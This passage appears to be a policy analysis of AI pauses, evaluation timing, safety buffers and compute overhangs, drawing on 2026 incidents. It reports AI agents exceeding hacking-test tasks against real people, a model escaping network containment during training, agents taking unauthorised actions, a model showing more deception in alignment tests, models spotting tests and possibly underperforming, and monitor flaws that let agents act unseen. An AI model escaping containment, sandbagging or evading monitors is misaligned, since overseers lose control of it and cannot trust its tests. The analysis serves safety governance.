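Even a perfect test gives no warning between one use and the next. METR's time-horizon measurements involve about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. In practice equipment fails, tasks need repairs and people have to check whether the model cheated, so the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR also has too few staff to test every release. Its list of recent models without a measurement has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

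The effect on d can be large. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a random time and does harm eight weeks later. The developer tests every 13 weeks and gets the results two weeks after each test begins, so a test helps only if it begins within six weeks after the ability appears. The chance of that is 6 in 13, or 46 per cent, slightly below the 48 per cent that monitoring needed. Testing every six weeks would catch every case with the same test. If harm came within two weeks, no schedule would help unless results arrived faster.

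Testing can also stop. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, reported in August, in which AI agents in a hacking test went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. It suspended its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. OpenAI released a new model on 3 September, while those tests were suspended. The company's own tests continued, but for several weeks the government had a weaker independent check on the ability that worried OpenAI most. Such gaps may become more common, because stronger models are more dangerous to test realistically.

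### Models that suspect a test

A test is also less reliable if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. This matters for both alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and capability evaluations, which examine what it can do.

Recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests. In a study in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. The models often recognised an alignment test because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

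Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, because testers can't be sure it would behave the same way otherwise. But a model may mention that it could be in a test and still act as it would anywhere else.

The worry with capability tests is that a model might deliberately underperform. Testers can look for signs of this in its written reasoning and its actions, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also affect many tests in the same way. If it led the model to hide an ability in one test, it could do the same in the next nine, so repeating the test would add little evidence.

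### Safety buffers

Developers can allow for some of these errors by setting the alarm below the capability level they believe is dangerous, which leaves a safety buffer between the two. They then retest after each fixed increase in compute or fixed period of time, hoping that some model will fall inside the buffer before any model exceeds the dangerous level.

Suppose a developer believes danger begins at a score of 100 and sets the alarm at 80. Its latest model scores 78, so there is no alarm. If the next model gains 10 points, it scores 88, and the developer can stop with 12 points to spare. If it gains 25 points, it scores 103, and the first model to set off the alarm is already dangerous. The 20-point buffer between the alarm and the danger level guarantees a warning only for jumps smaller than 20 points. This buffer is a warning band that the developer has chosen, so by the earlier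 formula it would catch half of all crossings if every step were 40 points.

Anything that makes the test understate a model's ability uses up part of the buffer:

largest jump covered = buffer − amount by which the test understates ability

If better tools would add 15 points to the model's score, the 20-point buffer protects only against jumps of up to 5 points. The developer may also be wrong about the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

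Early company frameworks expressed their retesting rules in effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra computing power.

| Framework | When the company planned to retest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every twofold increase, and after major algorithmic breakthroughs |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
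| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements |

All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures show how they designed their first buffers and may not match the current rules.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety buffer. This left a factor of 1.5 for anything the tests had missed. Davidson estimates that one typical improvement in tools or prompts could be equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute. The remaining buffer would then cover only a 1.2-fold increase between tests.

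Rules based on compute also depend on capability rising with compute. Anthropic's three Sonnet models improved with almost no change in pretraining loss, so a rule based only on pretraining would have triggered no new tests. A limit on the time between tests covers this kind of progress if it is steady. An index that rises 14 points a year rises 3.5 points in three months, so a five-point buffer would be enough. Neither kind of rule guarantees a warning if one new training method adds 15 points at once.

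Choosing the size of a buffer is also hard, because capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no existing measure has equal steps like those on a thermometer. A developer might set its alarm at a tenth of the time horizon it considers dangerous, but that factor of ten can represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, and a tenfold buffer would have given much less protection in the first range than in the second.

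A developer can partly avoid this problem by making the buffer larger than the largest gain between successive models on the same test. This works badly for tests that models either pass or fail. On Zero Energy, the success rate went from zero to 100 per cent in one generation, so no buffer based on success rate would have helped, though one based on how many steps each model completed might have.

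A wider buffer catches more dangers but also stops more models that are harmless. With the scale-up model's starting numbers, each extra percentage point of detection justifies up to about 1.7 extra points of false alarms. For example, widening a buffer so that detection rose from 50 to 80 per cent and false alarms from 10 to 40 per cent would reduce the expected loss from 7.9 to 7.3. If the chance of danger were 5 per cent instead of 10, each extra point of detection would justify only about 0.8 points of false alarms, and the same change would leave the developer slightly worse off.

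## How a pause changes the jumps that follow it

A safety buffer works only if the gain from one model to the next stays small, and a pause can make that gain larger. Developers may continue buying chips and improving their methods while capability stays fixed, then use all of it at once when the pause ends. People who study pauses call this store of unused compute, algorithms or models an overhang. A pause also changes what developers know when they resume, because researchers have more time to study existing models but no stronger ones to study. The chance of detecting a danger in time therefore depends partly on whether and how developers have paused.

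### What builds up

In Gan's scenario, a developer that stops capability research for a year returns to it with four times as much computing power. If it then splits its compute between research and customers as usual, pausing for a year at the start of the 18-month period delays the end of that period by only about five months. The developer also crosses the upper half of the capability range in about two months instead of three. Algorithms don't improve during this pause, so growth in compute alone makes up for more than half of the lost year.

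Slower growth in compute would leave a smaller overhang. If computing power doubled once a year instead of twice, the same pause would delay the end by more than seven months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that companies' total compute will grow more slowly, because larger stocks of chips take longer to build.

Unused compute also makes an agreement between rivals more fragile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that everyone obeys while compute keeps growing. At the start, the trailing side would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years, it would need less than six months, so inspectors would have half as long to discover a breach and respond.

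Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that algorithms are harder to restrain than compute because research is harder to monitor. He cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader's performance in a little over two years. The estimate's 95 per cent range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so catching up could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause leaves researchers with less compute for experiments, though AI that automates research could speed up that improvement.

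How much a compute limit slows algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, and calculates that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of AI's time horizon. Under that assumption, a limit on compute also slows the growth of the algorithmic overhang. But the assumption rules out an AI that rapidly improves itself through software alone, which is one of the main fears of people who want a pause.

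A finished model that a developer holds back is the quickest overhang to use because it is already trained, but the amount held back may be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Waiting 60 days before using each new model for research delayed superintelligence by about four months, and waiting 14 days delayed it by 37 days. The delay and the overhang are both small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

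### The first steps after a year's pause

Suppose that capability normally rises by one unit a month, half from more compute and half from better algorithms. A developer finishes a model every two months, so each model is two units more capable than the last. Its tests have a warning band two units wide, just enough to catch every crossing of the danger threshold. The developer then holds capability still for a year. Afterwards, it takes four months to reach the level its compute and algorithms allow, in two equal steps.

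| What grows during the pause | Capability gained by month 16 | Largest step | Crossings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 16 | 2 | 100% |
| Compute and algorithms | 16 | 8 | 25% |
| Compute only | 10 | 5 | 40% |
| Neither | 4 | 2 | 100% |

If both inputs keep growing, the developer is back on its old trend by month 16, but its largest step is four times the usual size and its tests miss three quarters of crossings. They would miss no larger a share if the developer made a single leap of 14 units followed by an ordinary step of two. The tests catch a crossing only when a tested model lands within two units below the threshold, so the catch rate depends on how many models the developer tests on the way up.

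Averaged over the 16 units, models still reach each level six months later than they would have without the pause. The delay is a year at the lowest levels, and there is none at the highest.

### Whether the time gained is worth the faster catch-up

Almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, according to the December 2026 analysis by Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project. A limit on pretraining loss leaves better algorithms unused, moving compute away from capability research leaves chips that a company can move back, and a delay before using new models leaves models that are already trained. Unused algorithms may also leak, or a rival may steal them. The catch-up in their chart is for a cap on general capability. A limit on pretraining loss would create a somewhat smaller overhang than the chart shows, because post-training would continue.

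Some proponents of a slowdown reply to critics that an overhang makes it harmful only if faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They add that the fast catch-up may never happen if the limits last or governments lift them gradually.

In the example above, the safety work done during the year's pause would have to remove roughly 43 per cent of the danger for that pause to break even. This assumes that whenever the tests catch a crossing, the developer pauses and halves the danger. Without the year's pause, the tests catch every crossing, so half the danger remains. After it, they catch only a quarter of crossings, so 87.5 per cent of the danger left by the year's safety work remains. The estimate does not count the downsides of either pause.

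At Gan's central estimate, a year of safety research with its usual share of compute removes 64 per cent of later danger, enough to make the pause beneficial overall. If research were half as productive, it would remove 40 per cent, and the pause would do slightly more harm than good. But a developer that would have ignored its tests anyway loses no useful warnings by pausing, so any safety work done during the year is a gain.

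Catching up quickly can even make development safer. In Gan's model, a developer with more compute spends fewer months at the most dangerous levels, so less state hazard builds up. Gan works out the effect of a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing at all:

change in cumulative hazard = hazard while waiting − hazard avoided afterwards = 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173

A pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 per cent. Waiting adds little risk at that point because the current model is not very dangerous. After month 12.8, the current model is dangerous enough that the same pause raises the probability of catastrophe.

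This result assumes that the danger of advancing depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. Gan recognises that faster catch-up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed. This could happen if, for example, developers miss warnings when capability moves quickly, so the result is weakest for those that rely on tests.

### A cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project's preferred limit, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research, leaves a compute overhang. Larsen and Dean (2026), who propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, "roughly estimate" that setting it at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by a year.

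The example company starts with 64 per cent of its compute in capability research, meaning any work that makes models more capable, including experiments, data generation, training and the AI systems that help with these. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Compute freed from capability research would go to customers, safety research and similar uses.

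A year is a reasonable figure under these assumptions. Cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. If total compute doubles every six months, research compute takes just over a year to return to its earlier level. Gan's equations, in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, give a delay of 12 to 13 months for distant milestones and nine months for a milestone that is 18 months away.

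These delays depend on the cap staying in place. If the government lifted it after a year, the same equations give a delay of only three months for the nearer milestone. Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. A government that failed to do this would also lose most of the delay.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while more of a waiting period's benefits come later.

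### What people learn during a pause

During a pause, forecasters get no new data points on stronger models, and the old trend becomes a poor guide to the size of the next jump. In the example, a forecaster who extended that trend from the last model would expect the next one to be two units stronger, but it would be eight.

A pause gives people who build tests time to finish them before new models make the tests too easy. Evaluators could also test the models they had skipped and measure how much each model's score rises with better tools.

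Better knowledge of existing models may not be enough to improve forecasts of the next one if a pause makes the jump to it much larger. Suppose forecasts are usually wrong by a tenth of the gap in capability between the latest model and the next. If the gap grows from two units to eight, the usual error grows from 0.2 units to 0.8, so researchers would have to make their methods four times as accurate during the pause just to forecast the next model as well as before. If inputs stop growing too, the gap stays at two units and any improvement in their methods makes the forecast more accurate.

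Studying existing models is likely to be more useful than observing new ones when the existing models already show parts of the dangerous ability. Researchers can then measure the steps of a cyberattack separately, or give models hints and see how much help they need. Study is less useful when the ability appears only in models stronger than any that exist, because researchers may learn very little from more months with the old models and could settle the question only by testing a stronger one.

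The length of the pause matters too. Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that it would force safety researchers to test their ideas on models at or below GPT-4's level. This is a serious objection to a pause of many years, but much less persuasive against one of six months, because evaluators already have more work than they can finish on current models.

Developers could recover some of the missing evidence without training a frontier model. During the pause, they could test their new algorithms on small models and fit a new scaling law. They could then predict roughly how large the first pretraining jump after the pause would be, within the usual limits of loss forecasts. However, this would mean continuing some of the research that creates the overhang.

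Governments and companies also learn how to pause by doing it. Lifland and colleagues recommend trying moderate limits soon, partly to learn whether auditors can enforce them. They suggest starting with a requirement to use 5 to 20 per cent of compute for safety research. Such a trial gives evidence about how well a pause works, which testing models cannot provide, and it holds back so little compute that the overhang should be small.

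### Partial pauses that end suddenly

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him, but was unsure about the partial pause that campaigners might get. A temporary ban on large training runs could leave companies free to improve algorithms, post-training and hardware. He feared that once the ban ended, AI could progress much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race could become more intense.

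He described several ways such a ban might end. Developers might find a way to scale up that the law did not cover, governments might accept safeguards that looked good but were too weak, or people might decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Any of these could happen even if no one had made AI safer.

Karnofsky thought that one partial pause, a US law against training runs above the size of the largest existing models, would probably be good even without limits on hardware or algorithms, because it would signal how serious the danger was. He thought a pause through executive orders would be bad if the next government was likely to cancel them and enforcement was patchy. He had low confidence in both judgements. The two pauses differ mainly in how long they would last and how well governments would enforce them, which also determine whether a pause gains more time than is later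 lost to the overhang.

**Gradual resumption** would remove the large steps if developers kept to it. In the example, 12 units of progress have built up when the pause ends, and inputs add another unit each month. The table shows the result if no new model is allowed to be more than two units stronger than the last.

| Time between models | Months until the developer catches up | Models tested on the way |
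|---|---|---|
| Two months | Never | – |
| One month | 12 | 12 |
| Two weeks | 4 | 8 |

Every crossing would fall inside the warning band. But METR's tests can take two weeks or more, so the fastest schedule leaves almost no time to act on a result. The slowest schedule, which matches the developer's old pace, permanently leaves 12 units unused. A developer that broke the rule could jump those 12 units at any time.

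Lifland and colleagues describe the compute that builds up under an international agreement as "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapses. To address this, they propose "mutually assured compute destruction". Gan's learn-then-replay plan avoids a jump only if the developer keeps capability research to its reduced share of compute throughout.

**Limits on inputs** keep the overhang from forming. In the example, stopping algorithmic progress while compute grows reduces the largest step from eight units to five, and stopping both returns it to two. Larsen and colleagues would therefore combine any limit on loss with limits on research into pretraining algorithms. Limits on inputs need reliable checks. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get round almost any of them by doing the forbidden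 work on unmonitored compute.

Even a government that could track every chip would struggle to detect every algorithmic advance. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research would be frightening in itself. He suggests compute limits that become stricter over time instead. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, a limit meant to hold capability steady has to fall to an eighth of its original level after two years and a sixty-fourth after four. The limit would gradually cover smaller and more numerous computers, which are harder to find. Carlsmith expects a large coalition of countries to be able to hold back dangerous AI this way for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

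## What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times between July and October 2026, which provides some direct evidence of how a sign of danger leads to a pause. Most of these pauses followed an incident. One followed a test of dangerous capability and another followed a failed alignment test, but none followed a forecast alone.

| Halt | What set it off | Time from sign to halt | What stopped |
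|---|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face intrusion | Immediate after the incident, but weeks after the first signs | Research runs in which models could execute code or might reach the internet |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | The same incident, perhaps with a test of Astra | Probably up to a month | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release |
| From 7 August | A cybersecurity test of Astra | Not public | Internal work that fell short of new security rules |
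| 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet during training | Under three hours for the run itself | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Reported 28 September | Alignment tests | Not public | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

### After the July intrusion

OpenAI says that immediately after the intrusion at Hugging Face, it stopped all research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work job by job.

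The response was much slower when measured from the first warning sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), signs of trouble had appeared for weeks, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the company's new safeguards, adds that an internal service the models were misusing broke down on 4 July. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day.

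On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links this pause to the July incident, while OpenAI also mentions the evidence about Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI didn't publish a start date, but if the two weeks were over by the announcement, the pause began by 4 August. That was before OpenAI disclosed the Astra result, so the incident is the more likely trigger.

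OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in search of weaknesses and extend its monitoring. It had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, but now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In its announcement, OpenAI named no standard that it had to meet before the two weeks could end. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, however, while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

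### A capability test that slowed development

Astra is the closest of these cases to continuing and monitoring. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required since April 2025 that a model reaching a Critical threshold have safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. On 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

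The conclusion that Astra did meet the threshold came 25 days later. If OpenAI had waited for it before acting, it would have spent those weeks developing a Critical model under its old controls. Acting when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model meets the threshold requires less evidence than waiting for confirmation.

Still, the tests were run on a model that probably already had the ability, so the warning came before release but after the danger existed inside the company. Work also slowed rather than stopping completely. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work first in the queue, while other workloads continued.

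Developers can also change the rules that require them to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that had triggered the slowdown. The changes may well improve the framework, but a developer with this power could also make a slowdown harder to trigger.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during a training task and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

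OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the incident report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on its own defences. OpenAI also explained that in its safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe enough, it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it.

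During the pause, OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents' discoveries included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and its maintainers have since fixed it. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. The lasting change is that frontier models no longer have internet access while they train (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). OpenAI did not resume training the model that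 had got out, and planned a fresh run with more alignment work.

September was also a rough test of the August pause, whose two weeks of work seem to have improved detection more than containment. The pause did not close every route to the internet. But OpenAI had missed or misjudged signs for weeks before the July intrusion, while in September an alert came within 15 minutes, probably thanks in part to the wider monitoring.

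### A model that never came out

While training was paused, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

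It isn't public when the model first failed or how long the decision took. OpenAI did not resume the release, and instead released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Shelving a release removes the risk from public use, but not any risk the model poses inside the company.

The failure is more informative than a pass would have been, because suspecting a test may lead a model to behave well but is unlikely to make it behave badly.

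### From two and a half hours to 35 seconds

The slowest part of the September response was stopping the run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that the company built to speed this up. The system connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Output also stops if the system goes down. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores each job's permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

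The time during which a misbehaving model can do harm has three parts:

exposure = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

In September, exposure came to at most 168 minutes (15 + 3 + 150). If someone had ordered a halt on first seeing the alert and output had stopped 35 seconds later, exposure would have been under 19 minutes, or 89 per cent less. That is a large gain when thousands of actions can take place in an hour without a person reviewing each one.

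But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If that rule applied in September, they overran the limit by two hours. Staff may have hesitated or trusted the automatic shutdown, and Control Room solves only the second problem. OpenAI has now set its systems to stop a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

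The other new safeguard, 日本時事新聞 explains, is a review that a model has to pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before it goes to the public. The reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. Staff use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. For the most capable models, OpenAI adds outside testing before release and looks again at the alerts from staff use.

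These reviews would not have prevented the July or September incidents, both of which began in research, where OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The safety documentation OpenAI wants to require for frontier reinforcement learning would cover research, but the company says it is still building towards full safety cases.

### Danger that sets off no alarm

Stopping a model faster helps very little if nobody notices the danger for weeks. If it misbehaves for three weeks before anyone sees it, cutting the stopping time from two and a half hours to 35 seconds reduces exposure by about 0.5 per cent.

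The detection probability in the scale-up model can be split in the same way:

d = chance that someone notices × chance that the halt then comes in time

Suppose people notice half of all dangers. If a faster system for stopping raises the chance of doing so in time from 60 to 95 per cent, d rises from 30 to about 48 per cent, roughly the level at which monitoring became as good as an immediate pause. Even an instant halt could not raise d above 50 per cent.

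OpenAI's own records suggest that missed danger is a problem in practice. Since July, its review of past activity has led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents. One agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September. It is unclear how much of that delay came before OpenAI itself knew.

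Monitors can also have blind spots that capable models could exploit. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg notes that the two groups have not verified this. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Unlike a faster stop button, this could raise d, because the groups may well find problems that OpenAI's own staff have missed.

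### What the pauses cost

The August and September pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, or 25 days in total, though they stopped different work. The best reasoning models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so 25 days of progress is about one point. The true loss could be smaller because other research continued in August, or larger because some workloads stayed on hold after the pauses ended. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

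Releases slipped by weeks. OpenAI released what appears to be GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning, but the original release date isn't known, so the delay could be much shorter. GPT-6.2 arrived two to seven weeks after the planned October release of GPT-6.1. Some of that wait might have happened anyway, and customers got a newer model when it ended.

The permanent safeguards may delay work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, growth makes up for that overhead in about seven weeks. This delay is nearly twice the length of the two pauses combined, though it applies only to monitored work.

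There is no clear sign that rivals moved ahead because of the pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, but it must have done most of the work before OpenAI stopped. Any ground lost in 11 days would show up in later models, where it would be hard to separate from other differences between the companies. OpenAI believes its pause set it back against competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and uses this to argue for common rules. It has an interest in making that point, and it has published nothing that would let outsiders measure the setback.

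### One company, for a few weeks

The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work within hours or days and start again without an obvious collapse in its position. How effective the pauses were can't be estimated, because OpenAI did not publish how much risk remained before and after. The flaws it fixed are evidence that the time was useful, but most of them concerned containment, which is easier to repair in 11 days than a model's aims.

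The warnings are also too few and too selective for anyone to estimate the detection probability or the false-alarm rate from them. Outsiders see the dangers that OpenAI noticed and chose to disclose, but not the ones it missed or most of the alarms it investigated and dismissed.

The pauses were also too short to build up much of an overhang. Computing power that doubles every six months grows by about 4 per cent in 11 days and quadruples in a year. A long pause would also have to continue after the original fault was fixed, when staff and investors could see no particular reason to keep waiting. OpenAI's September pause was easier to sustain because it ended once the company judged that it had met its own two conditions.

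A joint pause would raise problems that OpenAI never faced, such as checking whether a rival had stopped and agreeing with it on when to resume. Even discussing a joint pause carries legal risk. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

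## Stopping rules compared under different kinds of progress

A company that pauses alone can choose when to stop and when to resume, as OpenAI did in 2026, but rivals that want to pause together need a shared rule for both. By December 2026, AI companies and their critics had proposed five main kinds of rule: an immediate pause, a pause triggered by a capability test, a limit on pretraining loss, a ceiling on risk, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Each requires people to foresee or measure something different, so the best choice depends on how AI progresses.

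### Pausing immediately

An immediate pause doesn't require a forecast or an alarm. Lifland and colleagues say the US government could enforce one by ordering AI companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers, which would leave none for training better ones. They believe the government could do this today with almost no preparation, although preparing first would make it work better and cost less.

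Under such an order, customers would keep the models they already have, which suggests a smaller loss than a complete shutdown would cause. A smaller loss favours pausing early. In the scale-up model, reducing the loss caused by a pause from 3 to 1 raised the detection rate that monitoring needed from 48 to 83 per cent. But the medical advances that Amodei hopes for would probably come from stronger models, so a long pause could still cause a large loss.

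Lifland sees the pause as a first step towards an international slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". If talks with China failed and American companies had to resume, the government would also look for ways to slow China. The aim is to prevent anyone from building AI that could end humanity until researchers know with high confidence how to make it safe.

Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and companies can build it safely. None of these reasons depends on predicting the next capability jump. In September, he warned that a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those in the July intrusion, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, or as early as March 2027. He and Lifland agree that the danger is close and that progress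 should slow, but disagree about whether careful companies can make the remaining risk very small.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to take this view because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to set a good example. Such a motive would be a reason to want independent evidence, but it wouldn't make the view false. Lifland's estimate that safety will take many years is also a judgement.

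In the scale-up model, an immediate pause has an expected loss of 8 however AI progresses, so it appeals most to people who expect jumps and doubt that anyone will foresee them. Its weakness is that, without strong evidence that resuming is safe, it may end only when political support runs out. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that nobody knows how to get such evidence and that nobody is likely to find out soon.

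### Pausing at a set level of capability

Conditional pauses became company policy in 2023. Anthropic's first safety policy, published that September, promised to stop training stronger models if their abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI's rule for Critical models, which slowed work on Astra, is a similar if-then commitment. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei now proposes a legal version that would let the government block releases, internal use and training that pose an unacceptable risk to the public.

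A capability trigger relies on some tested model showing signs of the danger before any model reaches it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger threshold lies within the next 16 units of capability, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. A developer covers the range with four new models, and its tests have a warning band four units wide. The other numbers come from the scale-up model, with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole series.

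| Kind of progress | Size of the four steps | Dangers caught by tests | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Accelerating | 1, 2, 4, 9 | 69% | 7.0 |
| Sudden jump, foreseen | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 44%, but the developer also pauses before the jump | 8.0 |
| Sudden jump, unforeseen | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 44% | 8.2 |

A capability trigger is clearly better than an immediate pause when progress is smooth, and still better when progress accelerates. It is slightly worse when there is an unforeseen jump.

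Foreseeing the jump improves the result by only 0.2. The last step carries so much undetected danger that the developer has to pause before it anyway, and that pause sacrifices as much as one at the start. The forecast would be much more valuable if researchers learned more from the later models. If a pause just before the jump removed 70 per cent of the danger instead of 50, the expected loss would be 6.

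Waiting for a trigger also assumes that people will still be able to stop when it occurs. In 2023, supporters of conditional pauses expected a later pause to be easier to get, because evidence would persuade people who had dismissed the danger as speculation. Critics expected it to be harder, because companies would have more money at stake and there would be less time left.

Events since then support both sides. The 2023 open letter did not lead to a pause. After the July 2026 intrusion, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked for the tools needed to slow down, and Amodei, who thinks that pausing in 2023 made little sense, called for slower progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. But Karpf also points out that Anthropic was by then winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public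 and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Support for slowing down had grown, but slowing down had also become more expensive. The change in opinion also followed an incident that did little damage, and the next danger may not start with a minor incident.

Companies have made their promises more conditional on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, reasoning that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. These changes are understandable, but a company that sees a clear alarm might now only check what its rivals are doing rather than pause.

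Some rules let a company continue once it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. Larsen and colleagues think one such rule, a promise to "write a viable safety case," is easier to game than a limit on a number such as pretraining loss.

### A limit on pretraining loss

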